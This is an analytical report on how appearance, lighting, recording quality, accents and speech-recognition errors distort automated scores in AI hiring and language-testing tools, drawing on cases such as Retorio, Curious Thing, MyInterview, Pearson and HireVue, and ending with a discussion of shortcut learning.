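A wrongly low score is more dangerous, because a rejected candidate never reaches the skills test. Even in Gray's process, the software's assessment came before that test, and he took it into account. Retorio also advertised its software for this early stage, and its *Video recruitment done right* promises easier pre-screening and a reduction of up to 70% in hiring time. Some of that saving may come from replacing phone calls with recordings. But if recruiters also save time by watching fewer videos to the end, the score influences whose video they watch, so it filters candidates even though a person makes every rejection.

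Hohenberger's defence has some force as an argument about how much harm a bad score does, but it doesn't address whether the score is bad. A recruiter who sees a conscientiousness score can't tell that it would have been different without the glasses, and so can't correct for them.

### The Personality Machine

In 2022, Drage and Mackereth worked with six computer science students at the University of Cambridge to build the *Personality Machine*, a simple version of this technology that anyone could try. It runs in a web browser and scores a person's image on each of the Big Five personality traits. Users can put on glasses, change the lighting or apply a filter and watch the scores change. The tool also shows which parts of the face contributed most to the result. In a BBC report, *AI tools fail to reduce recruitment bias*, Drage says that changing the contrast, brightness or saturation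 alters the scores.

AIhub's *Studying AI recruitment tools* (2022) presents a model built by students alongside two researchers' criticism of software that infers personality from regions of the face. Ong, one of the students, said such tools often find spurious correlations between personality and properties like brightness. He called the students' model a toy version of what they believed companies used.

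The Personality Machine shows that someone can build a working Big Five predictor, get plausible-looking scores from it and find that changing an image's brightness changes them. The students had no access to Retorio's training data or code. A commercial developer with far more videos might have trained a model that is less sensitive to lighting, for instance by randomly brightening and darkening the training clips. The Personality Machine also rates still images, whereas a hiring tool can average over thousands of frames and include the voice and the words. Its results make BR's findings easier to believe, but it didn't test a commercial product.

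### A test from 2026

No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied glasses, lighting or the background in a commercial video assessment. The closest is Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, which investigated two recruitment platforms in January and February 2026. One of them, Talenteria, offers video interviews in which a synthetic interviewer asks preset questions and adds follow-ups. The software then scores each answer and gives the candidate an average out of 10.

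Two staff members of the campaign group played the candidates, one applying to be a legal officer and the other a technologist. According to Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026), each prepared a scripted answer to every planned question and repeated it in every interview. The follow-up questions varied, so they answered each one by saying that it was a great question and that they would have to get back to the interviewer. Over 16 sessions, the software gave different scores to the same scripted answers. The legal officer candidate's scores for these answers ranged from 4.9 to 6.0.

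The testers did not deliberately change the picture and could not find out how Talenteria scored answers, so it is unclear whether the picture affected the scores. The differences could have come from small changes in delivery, the follow-up questions or technical faults, since the interviewer sometimes repeated a question or failed to ask the next one.

They could also have come from the scoring itself. In another part of the investigation, the testers submitted one CV to ten identical advertisements for the legal officer job, and Talenteria's scores for it ranged from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10. A CV has no lighting or tone of voice, so the software evidently produced differences of this size from identical text. Talenteria told Privacy International that it had since moved from a GPT-4-generation model to GPT-5 and updated its scoring, so the current product's scores may vary less, or in a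 different way.

This seriously complicates any attempt to repeat BR's experiment on such a tool. The spread of 1.1 points in the legal officer's interviews is 11% of the scale, slightly more than the glasses effect if BR's scores ran to 100. A candidate who records one interview with glasses and one without could easily see a difference that large even if glasses had no effect on the score. Random variation could also hide a real effect of the same size, so testers would need many repeated interviews to distinguish a real effect from noise.

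## The sound: tone of voice, recording quality and accent

Retorio's scores barely changed when BR altered the sound of its clips, but some other products depended far more on the voice. Curious Thing, for example, interviewed candidates by phone, so it had no video to score. In such a system, a poor microphone or an unfamiliar accent can cause speech recognition errors, so that the software scores words the candidate never said. Either can also change the software's measurements of the voice, even if the transcript is correct.

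### What software measures in a voice

A microphone turns changes in air pressure into a list of numbers, often 16,000 per second. Software usually cuts this list into overlapping frames of about 25 milliseconds, with a new frame starting every 10 milliseconds, so a two-minute answer yields about 12,000 frames. The software measures each frame and then computes averages and ranges over the whole answer.

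Loudness comes from the size of the numbers in a frame, and engineers express it in decibels. If two sounds have amplitudes A and B, the difference between them in decibels is

20 × log₁₀(A / B).

When a candidate leans back from 30 to 60 centimetres from the microphone, the amplitude of the voice that reaches it roughly halves, so the recording is about 6 decibels quieter even if the candidate speaks just as loudly. Many phones and calling apps compensate by turning quiet speech up and loud speech down. This removes some of the effect of distance, but it also makes lively and flat deliveries sound more alike.

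Pitch is the rate at which the vocal folds open and close. Software often measures it by sliding a copy of the frame along the original until the two match. If they match after 5 milliseconds, the voice repeats 200 times a second, or 200 hertz. But the frame also matches after 10 milliseconds, or two cycles, and if noise makes that match look better, the software records 100 hertz. A few such errors make a steady voice appear to jump down an octave and back. If a model had learned to associate varied pitch with extraversion, a noisy line could raise the candidate's score.

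Traditional phone lines carry only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 hertz. The pitch of most adult voices is below 300 hertz, so the software has to infer it from the overtones that remain. For example, overtones at 400, 600 and 800 hertz imply a pitch of 200. This usually works, but noise can hide some of the overtones. The narrow band also cuts off much of the high-frequency hiss that distinguishes an "s" from an "f".

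The same answer could look fluent in one recording and halting in another, because measurements of pauses also depend on the room, the noise suppression and the connection. Suppose the software counts a frame as a pause when it is at least 30 decibels quieter than the candidate's speech. If a fan is only 20 decibels quieter than the speech, its noise fills every gap and the software finds no pauses. Noise suppression can create false pauses, because it sometimes cuts off soft word endings along with the fan noise. A bad connection can also create them by dropping a fraction of a second from the middle of a word.

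The tone of a voice depends on how its energy is spread across low and high frequencies. To measure this, the software splits each frame into a few dozen frequency bands and takes the logarithm of the energy in each. Microphones strengthen some frequencies and weaken others. If X is the voice's energy in one band and H is the share that the microphone passes on, the recording contains X × H, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum:

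log(X × H) = log X + log H.

If a cheap microphone passes on half the energy in a high band, log₁₀ H is about −0.3, and the log energy in that band is 0.3 lower in every frame of the interview. Averaging over several answers doesn't remove the shift, so a random forest could separate people with headsets from people with old laptops.

A simple remedy is to subtract the recording's average from every frame. This removes log H entirely as long as the microphone stays the same. But it also removes whatever is constant in the person's voice, such as a deep or breathy tone, which a developer who thinks tone reveals personality may want to keep. The subtraction also does little about echo. In a bare kitchen, each sound bounces off the walls for several tenths of a second and overlaps with the next syllables. The distortion then depends on what the person has just said, so subtracting a constant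 can't cancel it.

Newer systems often skip this hand-made list of measurements. Whisper, the speech model that Zhang and colleagues used in some of their sound-only scorers, starts from a grid of the energy in each frequency band over time. The microphone and the echo affect that grid too. OpenAI trained Whisper on very varied recordings, and its transcripts stay fairly accurate in noise. However, a model can transcribe speech correctly and still retain traces of the room in its internal numbers, and a scorer built on those numbers can use those traces.

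It is hard to say how much recording quality changes actual hiring scores, because BR's altered soundtracks are nearly the only published test on a commercial product. Research datasets don't help much, since researchers tend to remove the worst recordings, as Zhang and colleagues and Leong and colleagues did. A model trained on the remaining recordings has little chance to learn that crackle is irrelevant, and a held-out test on the same cleaned data contains too little crackle to show the problem.

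### How accents change the same measurements

An accent changes many of these measurements even in a perfect recording. The throat and mouth amplify different frequencies for different vowels, and people with different accents pronounce the same vowel differently. Most Irish, Scottish and American speakers, unlike most people in southern England, pronounce the "r" in "car", which shifts energy between frequency bands. Many people in Belfast also end ordinary statements on a rising pitch, which a model trained mainly on Americans might associate with uncertainty.

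A model can use a speaker's accent to infer where they come from. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), which examines how language models evaluate job candidates, cites earlier research that identified regional accents with more than 80% accuracy, even from brief utterances. Male and female voices differ mainly in pitch and the resonances of the vocal tract, which are independent of regional accent, so a recording contains separate clues to region and sex. If human raters gave speakers with one accent lower marks, a model trained on the sound could reproduce the difference, even if the developers removed every mention of origin from the data.

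Accent is harder to treat than microphone quality because some of the measurements it affects can be relevant to a job. Long pauses in the middle of a clause may show that someone is searching for English words, which matters if the score is for spoken English, but they are poor evidence of low conscientiousness. Whether a feature is spurious depends on what the score should measure, so a vendor that uses one set of voice features for language, personality and job fit has to justify each use separately.

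### German answers in an English interview

In July 2021, MIT Technology Review tested Curious Thing and MyInterview and got voice-based scores that had little to do with what the candidate said. The reporters posted a fake vacancy for an office administrator and researcher on both platforms and described their ideal candidate. On MyInterview, they ranked characteristics such as attention to detail by importance and selected the questions. On Curious Thing, they chose humility, adaptability and resilience. One of the reporters, Hilke Schellmann, then applied.

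Curious Thing interviewed her by phone. When she answered normally in English, she scored 8.5 out of 9 for English competency. She then took the interview again and answered every question by reading aloud from the German Wikipedia article on psychometrics. The software gave her 6 out of 9 for English. She repeated the German interview and got another 6.

Schellmann also read the same German text to the camera for MyInterview, and the software produced a personality assessment and rated her a 73% match for the job. That put her in the top half of the applicants the reporters had asked to apply. According to a later account of the test, her interview in English was rated an 83% match, so answering in the wrong language and ignoring the questions lowered her score by only ten percentage points.

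The platform also gave employers a transcript, in which its speech recognition had turned the German into English words. It began "So humidity is desk a beat-up. Sociology, does it iron?" and went on to mention nematodes and mesons. Anyone who opened the transcript would have seen that something was wrong, but the match score alone suggested a reasonably promising candidate.

The companies gave different explanations. Clayton Donnelly, an industrial and organisational psychologist working with MyInterview, said the algorithm had inferred the personality traits from Schellmann's voice, not from the content of her answers. Han Xu, co-founder and chief technology officer of Curious Thing, said nobody had tested the system in German before and called the result an extremely valuable data point.

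Xu's reply would be reasonable for many kinds of software, since developers can't try every odd input. It is less convincing for a score of English competency, because such a score should identify people who can't answer in English. Software that recognises which language someone is speaking was widely available in 2021. Speech recognition systems can also usually produce a confidence value for each word, and a low average would have been a reason to withhold the score or ask a person to listen.

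The test therefore shows that neither product effectively checked whether an answer was valid before scoring it, but not which feature produced the scores. Donnelly's explanation may be right, but he was working with the company, and the reporters couldn't confirm it. The explanation also leaves open whether MyInterview always inferred personality from the voice or did so here because the transcript was useless. If it always did, a thoughtful answer and a rambling one in the same tone would have received the same personality scores. If it used the voice only as a fallback, the software had some signal that the transcript was unusable and still returned a match score.

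The words could also have contributed, at least to the match score. A model that counts words and phrases, like the one Booth and colleagues built for their mock interviews, can process a meaningless transcript as easily as a sensible one. Curious Thing's speech recognition may also have turned German into strings of rare English words, which a simple measure of vocabulary would rate as advanced. Reading aloud also tends to produce few of the hesitations that an English test might penalise.

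Several things changed at once between Schellmann's English and German interviews, so they don't form a paired test. In English she presumably spoke freely and answered the questions, whereas in German she read a prepared text about something else. Reading an English Wikipedia article aloud would have separated the effect of the language from the effect of reading. A silent recording would have shown the lowest score the software gives, and without that it is hard to judge how good a 6 or a 73% is. The two identical scores from Curious Thing show some consistency, but a system that gives a 6 to any input it can't interpret would be just as consistent.

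Fred Oswald, a professor of industrial and organisational psychology at Rice University, told the magazine that "we really can't use intonation as data for hiring" because it isn't a reliable indicator of personality. He also doubted that open-ended questions are a good way to measure personality. Questionnaires, including common tests of the Big Five, give people fixed options, so everyone responds to the same thing. He thought automated interviews could become more structured and standardised, but that the data and designs needed to support personality scores were not yet adequate.

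Outgoing people may on average speak louder and with more varied pitch, and a vendor could argue that human interviewers respond to this too. But a weak average link would not justify inferring one person's traits from a few minutes of sound. Intonation also varies with accent, first language and task. In the German interviews, Schellmann's intonation probably reflected her reading from an encyclopedia more than her character.

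### An Irish vet fails an English test

Curious Thing gave a fairly good English score to someone speaking German. Four years earlier, an automated test in Australia seems to have scored a native English speaker too low. Louise Kennedy, an Irish horse vet with two degrees, had worked in Australia for two years on a skilled worker visa and wanted permanent residency. She took the Pearson Test of English Academic, which uses voice recognition technology to assess speaking, and scored below the 79 out of 90 she needed for that skill, according to The New Daily's *Automated English test for visa applicants fails native speakers* (2017).

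The test used software to score recorded speech on the basis of human marks, as many hiring tools do, though it was not itself a hiring tool. Candidates read sentences aloud and described images, among other tasks. Rappler's *Oral computer test deems native English speaker not fluent enough*, an Agence France-Presse story, reported that Kennedy did well in comprehension and writing and failed only the spoken part. A general weakness in English is therefore unlikely to explain the failure.

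Kennedy's visa application depended on points, and she had 45 without a language test, according to SBS's *Irish vet fails oral English test for 'impossible' skilled visa application*. "Proficient" English was worth 10 points and "superior" English 20. She earned the 10 but needed the 20 to qualify. The immigration department said Irish nationals did not have to take an English test to meet the requirements for that visa, but she still needed the extra points.

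Kennedy blamed the technology, but Pearson stood by its process and offered her another attempt. In SBS's *'Shocked' Irish vet denied visa after failing oral English test* (2017), the company said it had assessed responses from more than 10,000 candidates in more than 120 language groups, and that human raters had marked nearly 400,000 spoken responses. Sasha Hampson, Pearson's head of English for Asia Pacific, said the automated system was not affected by appearance or personality, or by the tiredness and bad moods that lead human examiners to make errors.

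This is a lot of data, but it doesn't settle whether the software scored Kennedy correctly. The 400,000 responses came to about 40 per candidate, so they represent only about 10,000 different voices. The number of language groups also doesn't show how many Irish speakers were included, since a list of first languages would group Kennedy with Americans and Australians. A scorer can agree closely with human raters across thousands of learners and still misjudge a type of speaker who rarely takes the test. A candidate's appearance doesn't affect the software's score, which is a real advantage over a face-to-face examiner, but Kennedy's complaint was not about appearance.

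SBS's *PTE company* reports a better reply from Pearson. Hampson told the Australian news agency AAP that the test was about demonstrating particular skills, and the company said native speakers should not assume they would get a perfect score. That is fair, because a native speaker can mumble, lose track while describing an image or misunderstand the task, and 79 out of 90 is a high threshold. But if a vet who studied and worked in English falls short, it is reasonable to ask whether that threshold reflects the English that skilled work requires.

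Nobody has shown that an unfamiliar accent caused the result, though it is the obvious explanation. The same SBS report mentions an Australian citizen who complained that their spoken score on the Pearson test was too low for nursing. If that person had an ordinary Australian accent, accent would be a weak explanation for an Australian test, and how fluent speakers approach the tasks might matter more. For instance, they may speak too fast or run words together. Two complaints also can't show how often the test misjudged native speakers, because the many who passed had no reason to complain.

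Pearson could have learned more by asking human raters to mark Kennedy's recordings, without seeing the automated score, than from another attempt at the test. A much higher human mark would have pointed to a scoring error. A retake can correct a score lowered by a cough or a moment of confusion, but a scorer that systematically misjudges an accent will probably do so again.

### Accents in general-purpose speech models

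Older systems kept the words and the voice measurements separate, so a developer could drop the voice and score only the transcript. Many newer language models take in sound directly, so they receive the accent, pitch and background noise along with the words. An employer or vendor can have such a model judge a recorded answer with a single instruction. Several 2026 studies tested whether accent affects these models' output. All of them used general-purpose models, not a hiring vendor's product.

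*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) compared how well three models, LFM2-Audio, OmniVinci and Qwen3-Omni, responded to speakers with different English accents. Another language model judged the responses, and 18 people checked its decisions. LFM2-Audio had the largest gap in helpfulness, 0.59 points between its highest score, for Southern British accents, and its lowest, for Eastern European accents. Qwen3-Omni gave the best responses overall, and its gap was only 0.14 points. Two of the three models transcribed all the accents about equally well, so misheard words probably don't explain the differences in those two.

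The strength of the effect depended on how the researchers measured it. When the judge had to choose between responses to two accents, responses to Eastern European speakers won only 31.6% of the time and lost overall to every other accent. The models were about equally polite to everyone, with 88% of respectfulness comparisons ending in a tie, so a speaker would have had trouble noticing that the advice was less helpful.

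In a third method, the judge picked the best and worst response from a group. The researchers fitted a Plackett–Luce model to 238 of these judgements. It gives each accent a worth, and the probability that an accent's response comes first is its worth divided by the total worth of the group. The estimates ranged from 0.151 to 0.184. In a direct choice between the accents at the two ends of that range, the better one would win with a probability of

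0.184 / (0.184 + 0.151) = 0.55,

which is close to a coin toss. No accent differed significantly from mainstream American English. The three methods together suggest a small effect that varies by model, with Eastern European speakers the most likely to be at a disadvantage. And the judge rated the models' advice to the speakers, whereas a hiring tool rates the speakers themselves.

*VIBE* (2026) included a task closer to hiring, in which models reviewed a candidate. It used recordings of real people and measured how much the models' open-ended responses changed with the speaker's accent on this and four other tasks, including giving advice. The main accent test used the Speech Accent Archive, in which every speaker reads the same paragraph. The researchers then repeated the test on L2-ARCTIC, in which 24 non-native English speakers read a larger and more varied set of sentences.

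The measure was a normalised form of total variation distance, which compares how often two groups get each possible answer from a model. If a model recommends 60% of the speakers with one accent and 55% of those with another, and rejects the rest, the unnormalised distance is half the sum of the differences, (5 + 5) / 2, or 5 percentage points. On L2-ARCTIC, the average across the models was 8.25 for advice but 1.97 for candidate review, the lowest of the five tasks. The main test had shown the same pattern.

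This is moderately good news for employers, though the reason for the low figure is unclear. Developers may have trained their models specifically to avoid discrimination in hiring, in which case a differently worded request might get around the training. Accent bias also varied widely between models. One model, DeSTA, showed the most on four of the five tasks, so a vendor's choice of model could matter more than the average suggests.

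Real recordings avoid the artificial quality of a computer-generated accent, but people with different accents also differ in age, voice and recording equipment. With 24 speakers, a few unusual voices could affect a whole group's result. The second collection partly addresses this concern, because the models that showed the most accent bias on one collection also tended to show the most on the other, with a rank correlation of 0.76 (1 would mean an identical order). That would be unlikely if the results came only from quirks of one set of recordings.

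Testing a model with a script unrelated to the job may also exaggerate the effect of the voice. A standard reading passage contains no information about the candidate's experience, so the model has little to judge except the sound. In a real interview, the content of a good answer might outweigh the accent, much as human raters seem to rely less on the background when they have a full answer to judge. Only a test with realistic answers can show whether this happens.

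Other irrelevant factors also influence these models, perhaps more than accent does. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) tested nine audio models on spoken multiple-choice questions and found them most sensitive to the language of the question and the order of the answer options. A vendor that asks a model to choose between "strong", "adequate" and "weak" might therefore get different results by listing "weak" first. If the order stayed fixed, this effect would apply to every candidate alike, whereas an accent effect would fall on the same people in every interview they took.

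## The transcript: accents and speech recognition errors

A vendor can keep the sound of an accent away from the scoring model by giving the model only a transcript, as HireVue does. But speech recognition makes more mistakes with some speakers than with others, and those mistakes can change the score.

According to HireVue's *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025), the company's scoring has three steps. First, a transcription service called Rev.ai turns the recording into text. A language model called CUSTARD, which HireVue adapted from the public model RoBERTa and trained further on interviews, then turns each answer into 768 numbers that represent its meaning. Finally, a regression model converts those numbers into a score for one competency, such as adaptability. A regression of this kind typically multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

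score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₇₆₈x₇₆₈.

An accent can change a candidate's score even though it isn't directly encoded in the 768 numbers. If it leads Rev.ai to write "listed" when the candidate said "listened", some of those numbers change, and so does the score.

Amazon's researchers built a similar system for a hiring simulation in which people record spoken replies to workplace scenarios. In *Developing and Validating Automated Scoring for an Audio Constructed Response Simulation*, Liu, McNeney and colleagues explain that they left out the sound so that the model could not use accent or pitch directly. Accents can still affect the score through transcription errors.

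### Two transcripts with the same error rate

The standard measure of a transcript's accuracy is the word error rate. Someone types out the recording carefully, and software finds the smallest number of changes that would turn this correct version into the machine's version. The formula is

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N,

where S, D and I are the numbers of words substituted, deleted and inserted, and N is the number of words spoken.

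Suppose an employer asks about a conflict at work and the candidate answers in 20 words:

"When two colleagues argued about the deadline, I listened to both, and we agreed on a new plan by Friday."

One speech recognition system might produce this:

"When two colleagues argued about a deadline, I listened to both, and we agreed on new plan by the Friday."

It contains one substitution ("a" for "the"), one deletion ("a" before "new") and one insertion ("the" before "Friday"), so the word error rate is (1 + 1 + 1) / 20 = 15%. Another system might produce this:

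"When two colleagues argued about the deadline, I listed to both, and we agreed on no plan by Friday."

This version has two substitutions and one deletion, so its word error rate is also 15%. The first transcript is clumsy, but it contains everything a rater needs to judge how the candidate handles conflict. In the second, the mention of listening is missing and the attempt to settle the argument fails.

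A scorer that considers each word in context may partly recover from "listed to both", because the phrase is odd and the intended word is easy to guess. It is unlikely to recover from "agreed on no plan", which is normal English. Errors that produce a plausible sentence are therefore the most dangerous, but the word error rate gives them the same weight as a missing "a".

Many transcription errors may be harmless. *Invisible Filters* (2025), which studied cultural bias in language models' hiring evaluations, used OpenAI's Whisper to transcribe interviews and found that most errors involved names. A misspelled employer name shouldn't affect a teamwork score. But the researchers caution that subtler errors may have affected the language features they measured, particularly in the interviews from India.

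### How error rates differ between speakers

In the best-known comparison, from 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers. The average word error rate was 35% for the Black speakers and 19% for the white speakers, according to Digital Watch's *Speech recognition systems present racial disparities, study finds*. The researchers thought people with regional or non-native accents could have similar problems. Stanford News (2020) pointed out that many companies were already using speech recognition to screen applicants.

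The white speakers in that study were Californians, so region may explain part of the gap. *Context-sensitive evaluation of automatic speech recognition* attributes such gaps to a shortage of African American English in the training data. This shortage affects both the part of a system that matches sounds to speech units and the part that chooses a likely sequence of words. A system trained on few examples of a dialect's grammar may identify the sounds correctly and still write a more standard phrase that the speaker never used. The paper also reports particularly high error rates in YouTube captions for speakers from Scotland and the US state of Georgia.

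Figures from hiring tools are rarer. Liu and colleagues had professionals transcribe 1,200 minutes of recordings from 467 Amazon employees and label each speaker's accent. They then compared the transcripts with those from Amazon's speech recognition, which they had adjusted for the task. HireVue published figures for Rev.ai in 2022. *Algorithm-facilitated discrimination* (Sheard, 2025), a study of Australian employers, discusses them in detail.

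| System | Speakers | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Five commercial systems, 2020 | White | 19% |
| | Black | 35% |
| Amazon's system | American accent | 11% |
| | Indian accent | 18% |
| | Chinese accent | 21% |
| Rev.ai, 2022 statement | English speakers in the US | Under 10% |
| | Non-native speakers, by country of origin | 12–22% |
| | Non-native speakers from China | 22% |
| Rev.ai, 2025 statement | White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants | 7–10% |

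Each set of figures comes from different recordings, so a lower number in one row doesn't prove that the system is better, but the gaps within each set are large. At the 2022 rates, a 100-word answer from a Chinese applicant would contain about 22 errors, compared with fewer than 10 for an average speaker in the United States. HireVue defended its choice of Rev.ai by pointing out that the alternatives were worse, with error rates of up to 45% for speakers from China.

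HireVue's 2025 figures look much more even, but they group applicants by ethnicity. Many Asian applicants in the United States are native speakers, and their accurate transcripts can hide poor ones in the group's average. If four-fifths of a group had an error rate of 7% and the rest had 22%, the average would be 10%. In the passage on accents, HireVue says that Rev.ai made fewer errors than competing services but doesn't give Rev.ai's error rates. HireVue's *AI Readiness Guide*, which draws on the company's 2026 statement, again reports an average error rate below 10% in English.

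Employers can't easily check such claims. Sheard interviewed 23 people in 2022 and 2023, most of them recruiters. Two had asked their vendor whether its system disadvantaged people with accents. The vendors reassured both but gave them no evidence. One recalled being told that the system was "really good at understanding accents". Another participant thought that if an answer was badly transcribed, the score for communication skills would measure the candidate's English instead.

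Koenecke raised the problem again in 2025 and named HireVue as a company that transcribes and scores applicants' answers. HireVue's chief science officer, Mike Hudy, replied that the assessments judge candidates only on job-related competencies and skills (Axios, *AI can't hear everyone equally*, 2025). HireVue intends to measure those skills, but whether its software succeeds for a particular candidate depends on the accuracy of the transcript.

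Speech recognition has improved a lot since 2020, and some gaps may have narrowed. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a November study of live dictation, found about the same error rate for messages with a mostly South Asian accent as for the rest, on every system it tested. But only 25 of the 90 messages had that accent, the reader was deliberately mixing accents, and a fan was running during 16 of the 25. The result is encouraging but is weak evidence about people who have spoken with an accent all their lives.

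The largest reported gap is for deaf and hard-of-hearing people. Robin Zhao and colleagues found in 2024 that several systems performed ten times worse for them and got half of their words wrong on average. This summary comes from *Complaint of Discrimination*, which the American Civil Liberties Union filed on behalf of a Deaf woman who had taken a HireVue interview.

### D.K.'s complaint against Intuit and HireVue

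The woman, known publicly as D.K., is Pawnee, uses American Sign Language and speaks English with a deaf accent. On 19 March 2025, her lawyers filed the complaint with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). It accuses the financial software company Intuit and HireVue of discriminating against her because of her disability and race. The details below are her allegations, and neither agency is known to have confirmed them.

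D.K. says she began seasonal work for Intuit in late 2019, helping customers with the tax software TurboTax. She asked for a human captioner to transcribe what callers said, but Intuit refused, so she relied on automated captions. Customers rated her well, but her performance score for following scripts was low. She alleges that she did follow them, but that Intuit's software failed to recognise some of her words and counted them as deviations.

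According to the complaint, her supervisors told her they could do nothing to make the measure more accurate and moved her from phone calls to text chat. She still received a bonus every year. In 2021 she became a Tax Expert Lead, supporting a team of about 400 associates, and her supervisors praised her communication. She also joined Intuit's Accessibility Team. She says she warned its chair in 2023 that HireVue's platform might exclude disabled applicants, and never heard of any action being taken.

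D.K. applied for promotion to Seasonal Manager in spring 2024, encouraged by a manager on the hiring team. In June, Intuit invited her to a HireVue video interview. She asked for human captioning again. She alleges that Intuit told her to turn on HireVue's subtitles instead, but that she found no such option when the interview began. She used Google Chrome's automatic captions, which made mistakes, particularly with complicated words. The interview had about a dozen video questions, mostly on management situations such as an employee arriving late.

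Intuit rejected D.K. in August. In September she received an email advising her to give more concise and direct answers, project confidence and "practice active listening". In *I Should Not Have to Fight for Fair Treatment in the Workplace* (D.K., 2025), she called the last suggestion deeply offensive. The email's return address and generic wording led her to believe that HireVue's software had written it after analysing her interview.

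Both companies deny the claims. HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told HR Dive that the complaint is based on a wrong assumption about the technology, because "Intuit did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment." Intuit said the allegations had no merit and that it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates.

If Friedman is right, no HireVue model scored D.K.'s interview, so transcription errors can't have lowered her score. The complaint includes neither a score nor a transcript from the interview, and it relies mainly on what is likely given the research on deaf speech. D.K. may be right about the email, but a person or another program could also have written generic advice. But the allegation about captions doesn't depend on who or what scored the interview. A candidate who receives a garbled question may answer the wrong one, and even a perfect transcript of the answer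 would not help.

If D.K.'s account is accurate, the earlier script score is better evidence of a transcription problem. Intuit knew what its employees were supposed to say, so anyone could have compared the recording and the transcript with the script. In an interview, nobody knows in advance what the candidate will say, so a wrong word is much harder to notice.

As of early December 2026, neither the agencies nor the parties appear to have announced a finding, settlement or lawsuit. Public Justice, one of the organisations representing D.K., lists no outcome on its case page, *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, the agencies first investigate and may then try to broker an agreement. If that fails, D.K. can sue within 90 days of receiving a right-to-sue letter. In October 2026, the ACLU (2026) filed a separate complaint in California against the testing company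 Criteria. It mainly concerns a test of emotional intelligence but raises similar worries about AI video interviews and accents.

### What happens to the scores

A worse transcript doesn't necessarily mean a worse score. Hickman, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Speech Recognition Bias in Personnel Selection*, tested this with two sets of mock video interviews, of 1,014 and 414 people. They transcribed the interviews in five ways, one human and four automatic, then trained and tested scoring models on the different transcripts.

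The commercial speech recognition services were biased in nearly all comparisons between native and non-native speakers, white people and people of colour, and men and women, though the size of the bias varied by service. However, the models' scores showed no meaningful bias as a result. They tracked human ratings about equally well across groups, and the average differences between groups were nearly the same in the scores as in the ratings.

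A higher rate of transcription errors may change a score only slightly. Suppose a teamwork score rises with the number of relevant words in an answer, such as "we" and "helped", and a candidate says ten of them. If each error loses a word, an error rate of 11% leaves about nine relevant words and a rate of 21% leaves about eight. That one-word difference is small compared with the difference between a talkative candidate and a quiet one. A model trained on machine transcripts can also learn to give more weight to words that are usually transcribed correctly.

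At an error rate of 50%, only five of the ten words would remain. Hickman and colleagues' result is therefore reassuring for the groups they studied, but it isn't enough to determine what would happen to someone with D.K.'s speech. Even if a group's average is unchanged, there may still be mistakes for individuals, such as "no plan" in place of "a new plan".

The Amazon results suggest that a small effect may remain for some non-native speakers. Human raters, who listened to the recordings, scored Asian employees from non-English-speaking countries 0.56 standard deviations below white employees. In the computer scores, which were based on transcripts, the gap was 0.68. For Asian employees from English-speaking countries, the gap was 0.20 in both sets of scores. The computer scores therefore showed a wider gap only for the group likely to have had worse transcripts.

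That pattern fits transcription error but doesn't prove it. The model may instead have given more weight than the raters did to vocabulary or grammar, which differ between native and non-native speakers even in a perfect transcript. Liu and colleagues didn't report scores from human transcripts of the same answers, which would have separated the two explanations. Most of the gap was already present in the human ratings. The raters had training in avoiding bias, but they still heard the accents, and some of the gap may have reflected real differences in the answers.

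### Measurement error or shortcut?

So far, this is a measurement problem, because even a sensible scorer would get the wrong result from a faulty transcript.

The scorer has learned a shortcut if it treats garbled text itself as a sign of low ability. It could learn this from human ratings. Suppose raters listen to the recordings and give non-native speakers lower marks for communication, fairly or unfairly. Those speakers' transcripts also contain more strange phrases, so a model trained to reproduce the ratings can improve its predictions by lowering the score whenever the text looks strange. A native speaker with a crackling microphone could then lose points too, even if the transcript kept every relevant word.

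Hickman and colleagues' findings count against a strong shortcut of this kind, at least for the models they trained, because such a shortcut should have widened the gaps between groups. HireVue's training procedure also makes one less likely. The company says it filtered out answers with audio problems or too few words, so the training data contained few badly garbled transcripts from which the model could learn the link. But this also makes the model's behaviour on such transcripts hard to predict. In an older help page, written when the software still used facial expressions, HireVue told employers that candidates who were very hard to understand might get an "Insufficient Data Error" instead of a score. That is safer than scoring them anyway, as MyInterview did when it gave a nonsense transcript a 73% match.

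Language models could pick up a similar tendency from their general training, even without training on interview ratings. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* gave models written interview answers with and without markers of an accent. About half the models showed no significant difference between the two. The evidence of a difference was strongest for Llama-3.3-70B, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁵. Chance alone would almost never produce so large a difference, but the p-value doesn't indicate how many points the accented answers lost. All the models, however, penalised hedging, such as "I think" or "perhaps".

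People may also misjudge a speaker because of a bad transcript. *Lost in Transcription* (2026) found that errors in automatic subtitles lowered viewers' ratings of both the speaker and the content. A recruiter who reviews a candidate's video alongside a faulty transcript might therefore repeat the software's mistake instead of correcting it. If a vendor used such ratings as labels, the next model would learn to score such answers as poor, even if the vendor later switched to better speech recognition.

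## What the cases show about shortcut learning

Only some of the cases involving the bookshelf, the German interviews and the faulty transcripts look like shortcut learning. A model that gives higher scores when a bookshelf is visible has probably learned a shortcut, but if a model scores a wrong transcript sensibly, the fault is in the transcript and not in what the model learned. Knowing how training can lead a model to base its scores on the room helps to tell these cases apart.

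### Several rules can pass the same test

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) explains the problem with a toy task. The researchers trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers changed the positions, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned where the shapes were instead of what they looked like.

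At least three rules would have solved the training task. A model could go by shape, by position or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The training pictures don't show that people care about shape, and all three rules would pass a held-out test. Only pictures that break the pattern, such as a star at the top left, can distinguish the rules. In interview videos, the competing rules might use what the candidate says, how confident the voice sounds and how tidy the room is.

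A model's design partly determines which rule it learns. A convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole picture, so it could not have used the stars' positions in this way. Training also tends to favour features that are easy to extract, and the average brightness of a video is much easier to compute than whether an anecdote shows good judgement.

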